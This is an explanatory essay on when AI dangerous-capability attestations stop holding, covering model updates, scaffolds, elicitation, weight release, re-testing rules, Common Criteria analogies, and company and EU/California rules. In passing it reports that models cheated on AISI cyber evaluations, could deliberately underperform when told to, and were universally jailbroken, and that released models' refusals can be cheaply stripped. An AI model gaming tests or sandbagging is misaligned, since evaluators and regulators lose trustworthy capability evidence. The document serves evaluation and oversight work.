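# When an AI capability attestation stops being valid: changes after testing, expiry conditions and re-testing

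## What a capability attestation claims and how it goes out of date

A dangerous capability test measures how well an AI model does at tasks that could help someone cause serious harm, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and some governments and independent evaluators run their own. The results affect whether a company releases the model and with which safeguards.

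*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting AI capability tests in chemistry and biology, and one of its examples illustrates what a test can show. The example concerns a small group with undergraduate science training and about $15,000, whose main obstacle to making a dangerous chemical or biological agent is laboratory technique. The test asks the model multiple-choice questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. If the model scores below 60 percent, the score of science undergraduates, the evaluators treat the result as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. If it scores higher, they have only weak evidence that it has the skill and must test further.

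Other tests take more work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described its methods in an October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Besides using question sets, AISI gives models tools and has them search for a hidden piece of text in a target computer system. Specialists also probe models by hand, and AISI compares people who have AI help with people who have only a search engine. The automated tests take a few days, and the most thorough tests take several weeks.

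A capability attestation is an evaluator's signed statement of what a capability test showed, made for people who cannot see the test. Those who act on it, such as regulators, customers, insurers and the public, are called its relying parties. They often want a below-threshold claim, meaning a claim that the model cannot do some dangerous thing to a stated level. An attestation can go out of date because the model, the software around it and the skill of its users all keep changing after the evaluator has signed.

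### Why relying parties have only the statement

A good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge, so evaluators withhold details when they publish. McCaslin and colleagues print a sample question about enhancing a pathogen, but they black out the pathogen, the gene and roughly a thousand words of the answer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, leaves out the details of the institute's high-risk tasks. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that a private company can hardly test for nuclear risk alone, so Anthropic turned to the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Even within the partnership, the agency had to keep some information classified, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

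Scores can be sensitive too, since malicious readers can use a high one to choose which model to try. Evaluators also have a reason to hide their questions from the developer, who might train on them. AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests.

McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation as the remedy. A developer may leave hazardous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement.

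Relying parties can check very little of this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results that Anthropic reported for two of its 2026 models. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined three commercial testing vendors and found that none of them signs evaluation results cryptographically, so anyone who trusts a report is relying on the developer's honesty. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

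### The claim in full

Written out, a below-threshold claim has six parts:

> Model M, in configuration C, with elicitation E and budget B, scored below threshold T on date D.

If S is the score, the claim is S(M, C, E, B) < T, measured on D. The claim can go out of date because of any of these terms.

- M is the exact model version. Developers update their models, sometimes without changing the name.
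- C is what surrounded the model in the test: its settings, tools, safeguards and scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes, retry and act over many steps. A developer can add web search a week later.
- E is elicitation, the work of drawing out the best performance a model can give, by prompting, tools, extra computation or training. Users may find methods that the testers missed.
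- B is the budget of attempts and computation. A determined user can spend more than the testers did, and AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on computation changes the measured capability.
- T is the threshold. In the laboratory example it is the undergraduates' score, and it would move if the evaluators came to worry about a different kind of attacker.
- D stays put, while the distance between it and the day of reliance grows.

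M, C and B make up the tested configuration. C and E overlap in practice, because a scaffold that testers build to draw out performance becomes part of what they tested.

Existing guidance already recommends that evaluators record most of this. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation techniques, and the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* lists the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for keeping evidence about AI systems current, adds permissions, memory, retrieval sources and the monitoring set-up, on the principle that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it.

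The dated sentence never becomes false, because if M scored 52 percent on March 3, it will always have scored 52 percent on that date. But relying parties want a reason to believe that the system in use today is below the threshold, which requires an inference from the tested system to the current one. Such an inference holds only for a declared target and use, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues about benchmarks generally. When people say an attestation has expired, they mean that this inference no longer holds.

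The bias study *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) measured how far language models favor an elite education when they judge venture pitches. The preference appeared in all sixteen model runs, across five providers and thirteen months. But one model's specific pattern of effects changed within a year, even though the model's name stayed the same. A below-threshold claim is also a specific finding about one model, so it is closer to the pattern that changed than to the general preference that carried over to later versions.

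### "Can" and "cannot"

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but failed attempts cannot rule the capability out, because an attempt that nobody has made yet might succeed.

Let A be the set of pairs (E, B) of elicitation method and budget available to the people one is worried about. "Can" means that some pair in A gives a score S of at least T, and "cannot" means that the maximum of S over A is below T. A test tries only a handful of pairs, so its best score is a lower bound on that maximum. After the test, A mostly grows, because people publish new methods and the old ones remain known. For fixed weights (the numbers that make up the model), the maximum can therefore rise or stay level, and it falls only if the developer removes some access.

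Samadi (2026) notes in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability because later techniques may reveal more. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much capability as a well-motivated actor could. A year later, it said it might still fall short because it often had no access to fine-tuning, did not use as much computation as it could have, and did not always build a special scaffold.

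A demonstrated ability stays demonstrated for that system, but later gains in capability can invalidate a below-threshold claim. Either result can also be wrong from the start because of a fault in the test. Scores come out too high when evaluators tune their methods on the same tasks they then test, and in July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A below-threshold result can be wrong if the model underperforms on purpose. AISI found that models could do this when told to, but it searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model reasoning openly about doing so unprompted.

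Some below-threshold claims are more fragile than others. A model that does badly on a very easy test of a skill is probably weak at that skill overall, which is why McCaslin and colleagues regard such a failure as strong evidence. A narrow failure on a hard test gives evaluators much less information about how the model might do with a better prompt.

A safeguard claim covers what the deployed system will refuse or block, however capable the underlying model is. It fails when someone discovers a new attack, even if the model has gained no new abilities. AISI found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. For two models released six months apart, this took about ten minutes of expert time for one and more than seven hours for the other. A developer that hosts its model can fix the weakness and test again, so a safeguard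 claim can become valid again, which a failed capability claim usually cannot.

If evaluators test a model with its refusals switched on, they may get a low score and mistake refusal for inability. A later jailbreak can then reveal a capability the model seemed to lack. AISI asks developers for a version without those refusals, as well as the one they intend to release.

### Five kinds of change

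Five kinds of change can undermine a claim that a model is below a capability threshold. The first is post-training, which is further training after a model's initial large training run, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers often continue it after release. The second is fine-tuning access, which lets customers train a hosted model on their own data without holding its weights. The third is weight release, after which anyone can run and retrain the model and no one can recall it. The other two, new tools or scaffolds and better elicitation methods, don't change the weights.

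| Change | Who controls it | Visible to outsiders? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further post-training (M) | The developer | Often only if the developer announces it | Yes, if the developer hosts the model and kept the earlier version |
| New tools or scaffolds (C) | The developer for built-in tools; any user for their own scaffold | Product launches yes, private scaffolds no | Built-in tools yes; a scaffold that others have published, no |
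| Fine-tuning access (M) | The developer opens it; customers choose what to train | The offer yes, customers' versions no | Largely: the developer can close access and withdraw the versions it hosts |
| Better elicitation methods (E, B) | Nobody; researchers and users find them | Only once someone publishes them | No |
| Weight release (M, C, E, B) | The developer, once; then anyone with a copy | The release yes, later modifications mostly no | No |

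Even the changes that developers control are hard to follow from outside. *Auditing a Moving Target* also reviewed providers' contracts and documentation, and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or a notice period. When providers disclose a change, they do so on a website, so an auditor who looks only at the model's answers will miss it. In both cases where the study could check an announced notice period, the provider had not kept to it. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores providers on whether an outsider can connect the model on offer to a specific published safety evaluation. A relying party who cannot make that connection does not know whether the model in use is the one the attestation covers.

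Reversibility matters because a developer who can undo a change can restore the conditions of the test. After releasing a model's weights, the developer can no longer do this. AISI adds that people can cheaply remove a released model's trained refusals and disable the monitoring around it.

### Void, suspend and limit

A change to a tested system can void, suspend or limit its attestation. Voiding ends reliance on the attestation for the changed system, suspending pauses reliance until a re-test, and limiting keeps reliance only for a narrower configuration or use. Suppose a developer adds web search to a model that evaluators tested offline. A relying party might limit the attestation to the offline version, if the developer still sells that version and customers can tell which one they have. It might suspend the attestation for the version with search until the evaluators repeat the test.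 If the developer instead replaced the model with a newly trained one under the old name, the attestation would be void for the replacement, because the evaluators tested a different model.

Others have proposed similar gradations. In *R-BED*, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on, and the response to a change is based on that dependency and the size of the change. The response can be a note in the file, a review by a person who confirms that the evidence still holds, or a re-test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the phrase "live certification and deprecation" for certificates that stay valid only while their assumptions hold and are automatically downgraded or flagged for review when a material change occurs. A material change is one large enough to undermine the reasons people accepted the conclusion. Much of the dispute over expiry is about who decides that a change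 is material.

### When to test again: AISI in 2024 and now

In its October 2024 post, AISI listed when a more sophisticated approach would test a model. The first occasion is when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, during training or deployment. The second is after significant changes to the system, such as new tools like web search, fine-tuning for a particular domain, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or the opening of a fine-tuning service. The third is after significant developments outside the developer's control, such as a new agent framework or a new way to elicit capabilities or get round safeguards. The list does not include the release of model weights. A developer can report its own changes to the system, but someone has to look for outside developments.

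In 2024, the same post called the science "too nascent" for evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. The institute has since tested many more models, and its public position has moved partway towards certification. In December 2025, AISI still described its results as a snapshot and warned that developers can update models after release. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that a network of government institutes agreed on such matters as clear objectives and separate reporting of each evaluation. How much to disclose and how best to test whole systems, as opposed to models, remained open questions. By October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, though the institute added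 that it did not seek to mandate requirements. It could not enforce a re-test in any case because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out, AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026 (AISI, 2026). The document covers automated evaluation with existing tests. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it does not cover agentic evaluations, red-team testing, expert capability assessments, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results. Yet AISI had warned in 2024 against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and a statement that a model cannot do something dangerous is such a claim.

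## The view that any change ends the attestation

On the strictest view, an attestation covers only the system that the evaluators tested. If the developer changes the weights, tools, safeguards or settings, the attestation is void for the changed system until someone tests that system. Security certification comes closest to applying this rule, but relaxes it in practice. The rule is inconvenient, but the case for it is stronger than that makes it seem.

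### The case for a bright line

Relying on an old score means inferring that the current system behaves like the tested one, and a shared product name doesn't support that inference. Shared training isn't enough either. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out that it can make two models' results related without making the models behave the same. The paper gives the example of legal research vendors who inferred the behavior of a whole product from one of its parts, advertising their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched an authoritative database. Magesh and colleagues then tested products from two vendors and found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

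Small changes to a neural network can also have effects that nobody predicted. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) warn that even benign updates can severely disrupt a model, which may lose old skills as it learns new ones, or lose its trained safeguards when a customer with no bad intentions fine-tunes it. Losing skills doesn't undermine a claim that the model is below a capability threshold, and losing safeguards mainly undermines claims about those safeguards. But both show that a developer cannot infer an update's effect from its purpose.

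An unchanged average score is weak evidence that a model's capabilities are unchanged. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reanalyzes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions without changing the models. Across 32 pairings of model and benchmark, the average score typically moved by 0.7 of a percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points, because the gains and losses mostly canceled out. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed these changes, including any gain on the few questions related to a dangerous skill.

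The developer knows most about a change and bears most of the cost of a re-test, so it has a motive to call the change minor. If any change ends the attestation, calling it minor makes no difference, because all that matters is whether the two systems are the same. An auditor with access to both sets of weights can check in minutes whether they match by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file. Customers of a hosted model can't do this, but if they learn of an unannounced update, they don't have to argue about whether it mattered.

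### Which links an update reopens

The strict rule treats an attestation as a single block that stands or falls together. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* breaks the argument from test to use into links, each of which extends a result from one situation to another. The paper describes both ends of a link by the same five fields:

- the object, meaning the exact system or workflow;
- the population, meaning the rule that decides which cases count;
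- the conditions, such as prompts and tools;
- the outcome that the evaluators record;
- the period the claim covers.

Each link also includes assumptions and the evidence for them. An auditor checks whether two links connect by comparing the fields where they meet. If a field differs, someone must supply separate evidence to justify the connection. If all five fields match, the auditor must still check whether the assumptions behind one link hold for the next. After an update, the auditor needs to recheck only the links whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes.

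Suppose a model scored 52 percent offline on the multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, below the 60 percent threshold. Different changes would require re-examining different parts of the argument.

| Change after the test | Link that reopens | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | From the tested model to the one on sale | The questions, scoring rules and threshold |
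| The developer adds web search | From offline answers to answers with search | The offline result, for offline use |
| Researchers show that models weak on these questions can still coach a novice | From the score to laboratory skill | The score itself |
| The developer redesigns its billing page | None | Everything |

This makes the strict rule less demanding. Claims that the change doesn't affect remain valid, and re-testing takes less work because the evaluators already have their questions, scoring procedure and human baseline.

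The approach is still strict about any link that reopens. In the paper's constructed example, a law firm tests a research assistant on 200 requests of one type and finds one defective memo after lawyers' review. This result meets the firm's standard, but the entry for any later version of the model has no estimate and is marked "unresolved". If a provider will not freeze a version or explain what it changed, the firm can give only a narrower or conditional approval. Rapid model turnover may make a use impractical, but "it doesn't make evidence about an earlier model applicable by default".

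However, the wording gives the developer back some discretion. The paper requires new evidence about outputs when the tested version "changes materially", and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics and AI, uses the same qualifier. A defender of the strict rule would delete "materially". Whether a change is noticed also depends on how precisely someone fills in the fields. If the object is "the March model", an update to its weights may not count as a change, but a hash of the weights would reveal it. No one has shown that the method improves decisions in practice. The law firm's results are invented, and the paper itself calls for a prospective study.

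### How security certification treats a changed product

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology, such as smart cards and network equipment. Governments recognize one another's certificates under a shared arrangement. Each certificate covers one version of a product, and *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), sets out what happens when the vendor changes the product.

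The vendor first writes an impact analysis report, which lists each change and uses the original evidence to identify what it affects. The certification authority reviews the report and decides whether the impact on assurance is minor or major. If it is minor, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a short maintenance report. An independent evaluator does not need to repeat the tests, but may have to check changes to the vendor's development process. If the impact is major, an independent laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.

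CCDB concedes that there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones. Sweeping changes may not affect assurance, tiny ones may undermine it, bug fixes can be minor or major, and several minor changes can add up to a major one. Japan's IPA, which runs the national scheme, therefore has vendors check the total change since the first certified version as well as the latest change. The same precaution would suit AI models, since a developer could otherwise get a long series of updates approved one small step at a time.

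European Union law is stricter in its wording. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, vendors must commit to selling only products "strictly identical" to the certified one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added definitions of minor and major changes. A minor change "does not adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate, while a major change "may" do so. A change with unknown effects therefore counts as major, so the burden is on showing that a change is harmless, as supporters of the strict view want. The certification body decides which kind a change is, and if the change is minor, it adds a maintenance report without issuing a new certificate.

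This caution can leave the vulnerable version of a product certified and the repaired version uncertified, because the regulation gives the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. The repaired version then has no certificate until the laboratory has re-evaluated it. Under an any-change rule, an AI developer that retrained a model to resist a newly discovered jailbreak would likewise have to choose between an attested model with a known weakness and a retrained model without an attestation.

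The international rules have changed since 2021. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, follows version 3.1 of the rules, dated February 2024, and keeps both maintenance and re-evaluation. The 2021 edition generally allowed maintenance for up to two years after certification. Certificates last five years by default, under a resolution in force since June 2019. The EU also sets a five-year maximum unless a national authority approves a longer period. In Japan, maintenance doesn't restart the certificate's validity period, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

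The five-year period is a poor guide to how long the evidence holds. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) calls the period administrative, a matter of keeping public lists and archives. It says certificates "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance" because nobody can predict new attack methods. The any-change rule does not account for attackers improving while the product stays the same. The Common Criteria deal with this through a separate re-assessment, in which the laboratory tests the unchanged product against newer attacks. If the product passes and the report is public, its certificate can run for another five years. In the EU, a product that fails loses its certificate, though it may get a new one with a different scope.

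Better elicitation is the AI equivalent of the new attacks. If only a change to the model could end an attestation, an attestation for frozen weights would stay valid indefinitely, no matter how much more capability users learned to elicit from them.

Some of the certification process would carry over well to AI. The vendor shares the full impact analysis only with the authority, and the public sees an edited version, which suits tests too hazardous to publish. The impact analysis itself would be harder to copy. A software vendor can trace a patch through specifications, design documents and test records, but further training may alter every weight in a model, and no design document links particular weights to particular skills. An AI developer could write a convincing analysis of a new billing page or perhaps a new logging tool, but for new weights it could report little except fresh test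 results. The process also assumes that the authority has an appropriate level of trust in the vendor's evidence, and those who think any change should end the attestation doubt that assumption.

### Do models change too often?

The main objection to the strict rule is that nobody could keep up with it. AISI's most thorough tests take several weeks. If a developer changed its system every month and each round of testing took three weeks, the version on sale would have a valid attestation for about one week in four. Relying parties would soon learn to ignore a status that was usually "void". Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues accept the strict view's premise that safety-critical uses need a complete re-evaluation after an update unless there is a guarantee in advance, but they add that this is often impractical because of cost, delay or missing data.

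Defenders of the rule can reply that a full re-test is unnecessary if the developer can show with less work that the new version is equivalent to the old one in the respect that matters. The developer can run the old questions again and compare the answers one by one. This takes much less work than designing a new test, but it needs enough cases to support a conclusion, because a small check can miss a real difference. The law firm in the constructed example will accept a defect rate of up to 3 percent. One defect in 200 memos meets its standard, because the true rate is then below 2.35 percent with 95 percent confidence. With two defects, the upper bound rises to 3.11 percent and the result is unresolved, even though the observed rate is only 1 percent.

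A mathematical proof would avoid this problem, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have a method for producing one. They look for a region T of possible weights, containing the current ones, in which every model keeps a stated property:

> For every set of weights θ′ in T, the expected value of φ(θ′, x, y) is at most δ.

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, φ measures how badly the model does and δ is the worst acceptable average. In the experiments φ is one minus accuracy, so setting δ to 0.1 would require at least 90 percent accuracy. The method has four steps:

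1. Draw a box around the current weights by giving each weight a lower and an upper limit.
2. Pass these ranges through the network in place of single numbers, which gives a range for every output. If even the worst outputs in those ranges meet the standard, every model in the box does.
3. Widen the box as far as possible while the standard still holds, then certify the result.
4. Train the model on anything, by any method, and move each weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit.

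The guarantee holds whatever data the developer trains on next. Because the evaluators have only a sample of inputs, they must leave a margin for sampling error. For an accuracy measure, this margin is √(ln(1/β)/2N), where N is the number of test examples and β is the permitted probability of error. With 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, it is about 3.9 percentage points. The computation is modest. Learning two small digit-recognition tasks took about 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

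The networks were tiny by current standards. One recognized handwritten digits and had two convolutional layers of eight channels each, plus a final layer. For photographs, the researchers certified only a small classifier on top of ResNet18, an image network that they left frozen. In the language experiments, they froze the embeddings, the lists of numbers a large model produces to represent a text, and certified a single linear layer that classified the texts. One such layer learned to detect hate speech in one dataset and then adapted to five others. Another learned to judge the sentiment of English reviews and then adapted to other languages. In every case, the guarantee covered accuracy on an earlier task.

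In principle, the method could certify that a skill stays absent. A developer could set φ to the model's accuracy on the laboratory questions and δ to 0.6, and any update inside the box would then keep the expected score on questions of that kind at or below 60 percent. But the computed ranges grow looser as networks get deeper and wider, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen. For a frontier model, the certified box might be too small to permit any useful training.

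Even a large box would guarantee only an average score on one kind of input. A "cannot" claim also has to cover long tasks in which the model's earlier actions affect what it sees next, and no one can write those down as a fixed set of labeled examples. The proof would also lapse as soon as a customer with the weights trained the model without moving the weights back into the box. So a developer that retrains a frontier model has no proof that the new version is equivalent to the old one, and must either test the new version or persuade someone that the change is too small to matter.

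## The view that only a material change ends the attestation

Company policies and AI laws usually require a new test only after a material change. After any other change, the old conclusion carries over to the new version. In principle this is better than requiring a new test after every edit, because it matches how a relying party uses an attestation, which is to draw conclusions about the current system from a test of an earlier one. But someone has to define "material", and someone has to apply that definition to an update the developer is eager to release.

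### The case for testing selectively

Many updates have nothing to do with dangerous skills. A developer might shorten a model's answers, correct its date arithmetic or train it to refuse more requests. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI can ordinarily fine-tune a model, distill it (train a smaller model on its outputs) or quantize it (store its weights less precisely) without adding safety measures, if it found the original to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which it requires safeguards before release. This does not apply if OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

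Testing too often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy on severe risks, from 2023, required a round of evaluations every three months. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that pace forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had finished one round three days late and that the extra days had allowed better elicitation. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But rushed testing tends to produce lower scores, and low scores support a claim that a model is below a capability threshold. Requiring more frequent tests can therefore produce more attestations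 but make each one less reliable.

The strength of this argument depends on how well evaluators can identify the updates that matter. Suppose a developer ships twelve updates a year, one of which adds a dangerous skill, and its evaluators have twelve weeks of testing time. A one-week test finds the skill half the time, and a three-week test finds it nine times in ten. If the evaluators test every update for one week, they have a 50 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. If they test four updates for three weeks each, their chance is 0.9 × p, where p is the probability that the dangerous update is among the four. Selective testing is therefore better when p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. If they choose the four at random, p is one third and their chance falls to 30 percent.

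### From compute steps to judgement

The first company rules made the choice with a number. They used effective compute, which is the computation spent on training, adjusted for better methods:

> effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

If a developer doubles its computation and also finds a method that gets the same result with half the computation, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic committed to running its full evaluations whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. OpenAI chose a twofold increase in its draft framework of December 2023, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold increase in May 2024.

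The increases in compute that triggered re-testing were closer together in time than they look. In a footnote on another subject, Anthropic's current policy gives an illustrative rate of progress in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a k-fold increase takes 12 × ln(k)/ln(9) months. OpenAI would have tested about every four months, Anthropic about every seven and a half, and Google DeepMind about every ten.

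A number fixed in advance appeals to relying parties because the developer can't redefine it when a release is due. But it was less firm than it looked. A developer can measure training compute but can only estimate the gain from better methods, and outsiders had neither figure.

The larger problem was that effective compute measures what goes into a model, which is a poor guide to the skills it gains and doesn't account for tools or scaffolds that a developer adds later. By April 2025, the link between training and capability had weakened further. OpenAI explained in its revised framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It was also releasing models more often, so it wanted automated evaluations that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

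Anthropic moved away from fixed numbers in stages. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold compute step but lengthened the calendar interval that ran alongside it. It also replaced a requirement to spend 1 percent of training compute on elicitation, and a sixfold safety buffer, with more general requirements. Anthropic said that new research can make a specific method outdated, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, and the current text has no compute step.

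These reasons are a better argument for using a different measure than for using none. If training compute no longer tracks capability, a company could base its trigger on a more direct measure, such as a stated gain on a named set of tests. Instead, the companies mostly used adverbs that set no measurable threshold.

### What the companies now count as material

Google has the most explicit test. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, applies to each new version of a model that Google has already assessed and plans to release externally. Google carries out another critical capability assessment, its full test for dangerous abilities, if two conditions hold:

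1. The version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
2. Google believes that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

To apply the capability condition, Google checks saved versions of the model when a post-training run ends. It looks at where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. To apply the justification condition, it may also run lighter versions of its dangerous capability tests and confirm that the model remains below the relevant level.

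Google compares the new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so small changes can't add up unnoticed. If ten updates each raise a score by one point, none looks material compared with the release before it, but the tenth scores ten points higher than the version the evaluators tested. The Japanese certification scheme also aims to prevent this.

The justification condition lets an evaluator treat each claim separately. Suppose the model that scored 52 percent on laboratory troubleshooting, against a threshold of 60, gets an update that makes it much better at programming. The update could undermine a claim about cyberattacks without affecting the laboratory claim, so a relying party who cares only about biology could still rely on it.

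Requiring both conditions creates a gap, however. The developer might train the model on a modest set of laboratory protocols, raising its troubleshooting score from 52 to 61 percent while its general benchmark scores hardly move. The reason for accepting the claim would be gone, but a reviewer who starts with general benchmarks might conclude that nothing meaningful has changed and never get to the laboratory questions. Google could fairly call the improvement a meaningful new capability, but only if someone looks for it. For a below-threshold claim, the justification condition would work better on its own.

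Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. The policy gives no number or test for "significantly". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, judges what it means. Anthropic last refined this rule in May 2026, and it remains in version 3.4, from July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest version on December 2.

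If a model is not "significantly more capable", Anthropic can leave it until the next regular risk report, which comes out every three to six months. If a model does qualify, Anthropic must analyze how the new capabilities affect its earlier conclusions. That analysis may use new tests, but the trigger does not require any. Because the comparison is with all the models already analyzed, whether a model qualifies can depend on whether Anthropic judges capability overall or skill by skill. A small model with unusually good laboratory knowledge might be less capable than last year's flagship in general but more capable in the one respect that an attestation covers.

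OpenAI's framework covers more kinds of change than the other two. The general rule brings in any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a safeguards report. Among the examples are:

- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features", if it makes an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable";
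- an incremental update or a distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The first example matters because a developer can open fine-tuning access or publish a model's weights without altering the model. A rule triggered only by a more capable version would miss both. The general rule is also better structured than one based on the size of an update, because it depends on how likely the system is to reach a threshold. "Plausible" is also a low bar, lower than "material" or "significant".

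The second example is awkward because OpenAI can only know that an increase is unexpectedly large after measuring it, yet the rule is meant to determine which systems to measure. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases.

This rule also doesn't match what an attestation promises. OpenAI wants to know whether it has dealt with a risk. Once it has adequate safeguards for a model above the High threshold, it can rely on them for later models. But a party relying on a claim that a model is below the threshold needs to know if the model has crossed it, however good the safeguards are.

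OpenAI's wording may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18, 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. That day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the level above High. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it reached that conclusion.

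### How the law draws the line

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each of its most advanced models, and has to keep the report current. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the Code. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for considering the risks acceptable, wording that follows the Code's central phrase. The framework gives three examples of what would trigger an update: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

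The Code itself goes further, with examples that include giving a model more tools, letting it use more computation when it answers, and developments that cast doubt on the earlier evaluations. Under the Code, a model can therefore lose the justification for its release even if its weights haven't changed. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

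Signatories also have to revisit the reports on their most capable models at regular intervals, with some exceptions. OpenAI says it need not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The exception for an imminent release saves work for the developer and the AI Office, but it doesn't help people who keep using the older model.

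For a model to count as similarly safe, the developer needs a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. It must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. For a below-threshold claim the reasoning is simple:

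> If S(new) ≤ S(reference) and S(reference) < T, then S(new) < T.

The developer compares scores on lightweight benchmarks, but S in the attestation is a score on a dangerous capability test. The conclusion therefore holds only if the lightweight benchmarks would show a gain in the dangerous capability. The exception is most useful for smaller and cheaper versions of an assessed model, which a developer can expect to score lower on everything.

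One part of EU law still uses compute to measure modifications. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission recognized that few modifications at the time would meet this threshold.

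This number is meant for deciding when a company has changed a model enough that it should share the original developer's legal obligations. It is a poor guide to whether an attestation still holds. AISI has warned that people can cheaply remove a released model's refusals, and doing so takes far less than a third of the model's training compute. A relying party who treated one-third as the threshold for a material change would keep trusting a system after its safeguards had been removed.

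The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider assesses whether such a system conforms to the Act before selling it, and must do so again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A change of any size can therefore be substantial, unless the provider planned and assessed it from the start.

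California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act does not define how much modification is substantial, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide. Google's two-part test for a "substantial modification" appears to be a response to this requirement.

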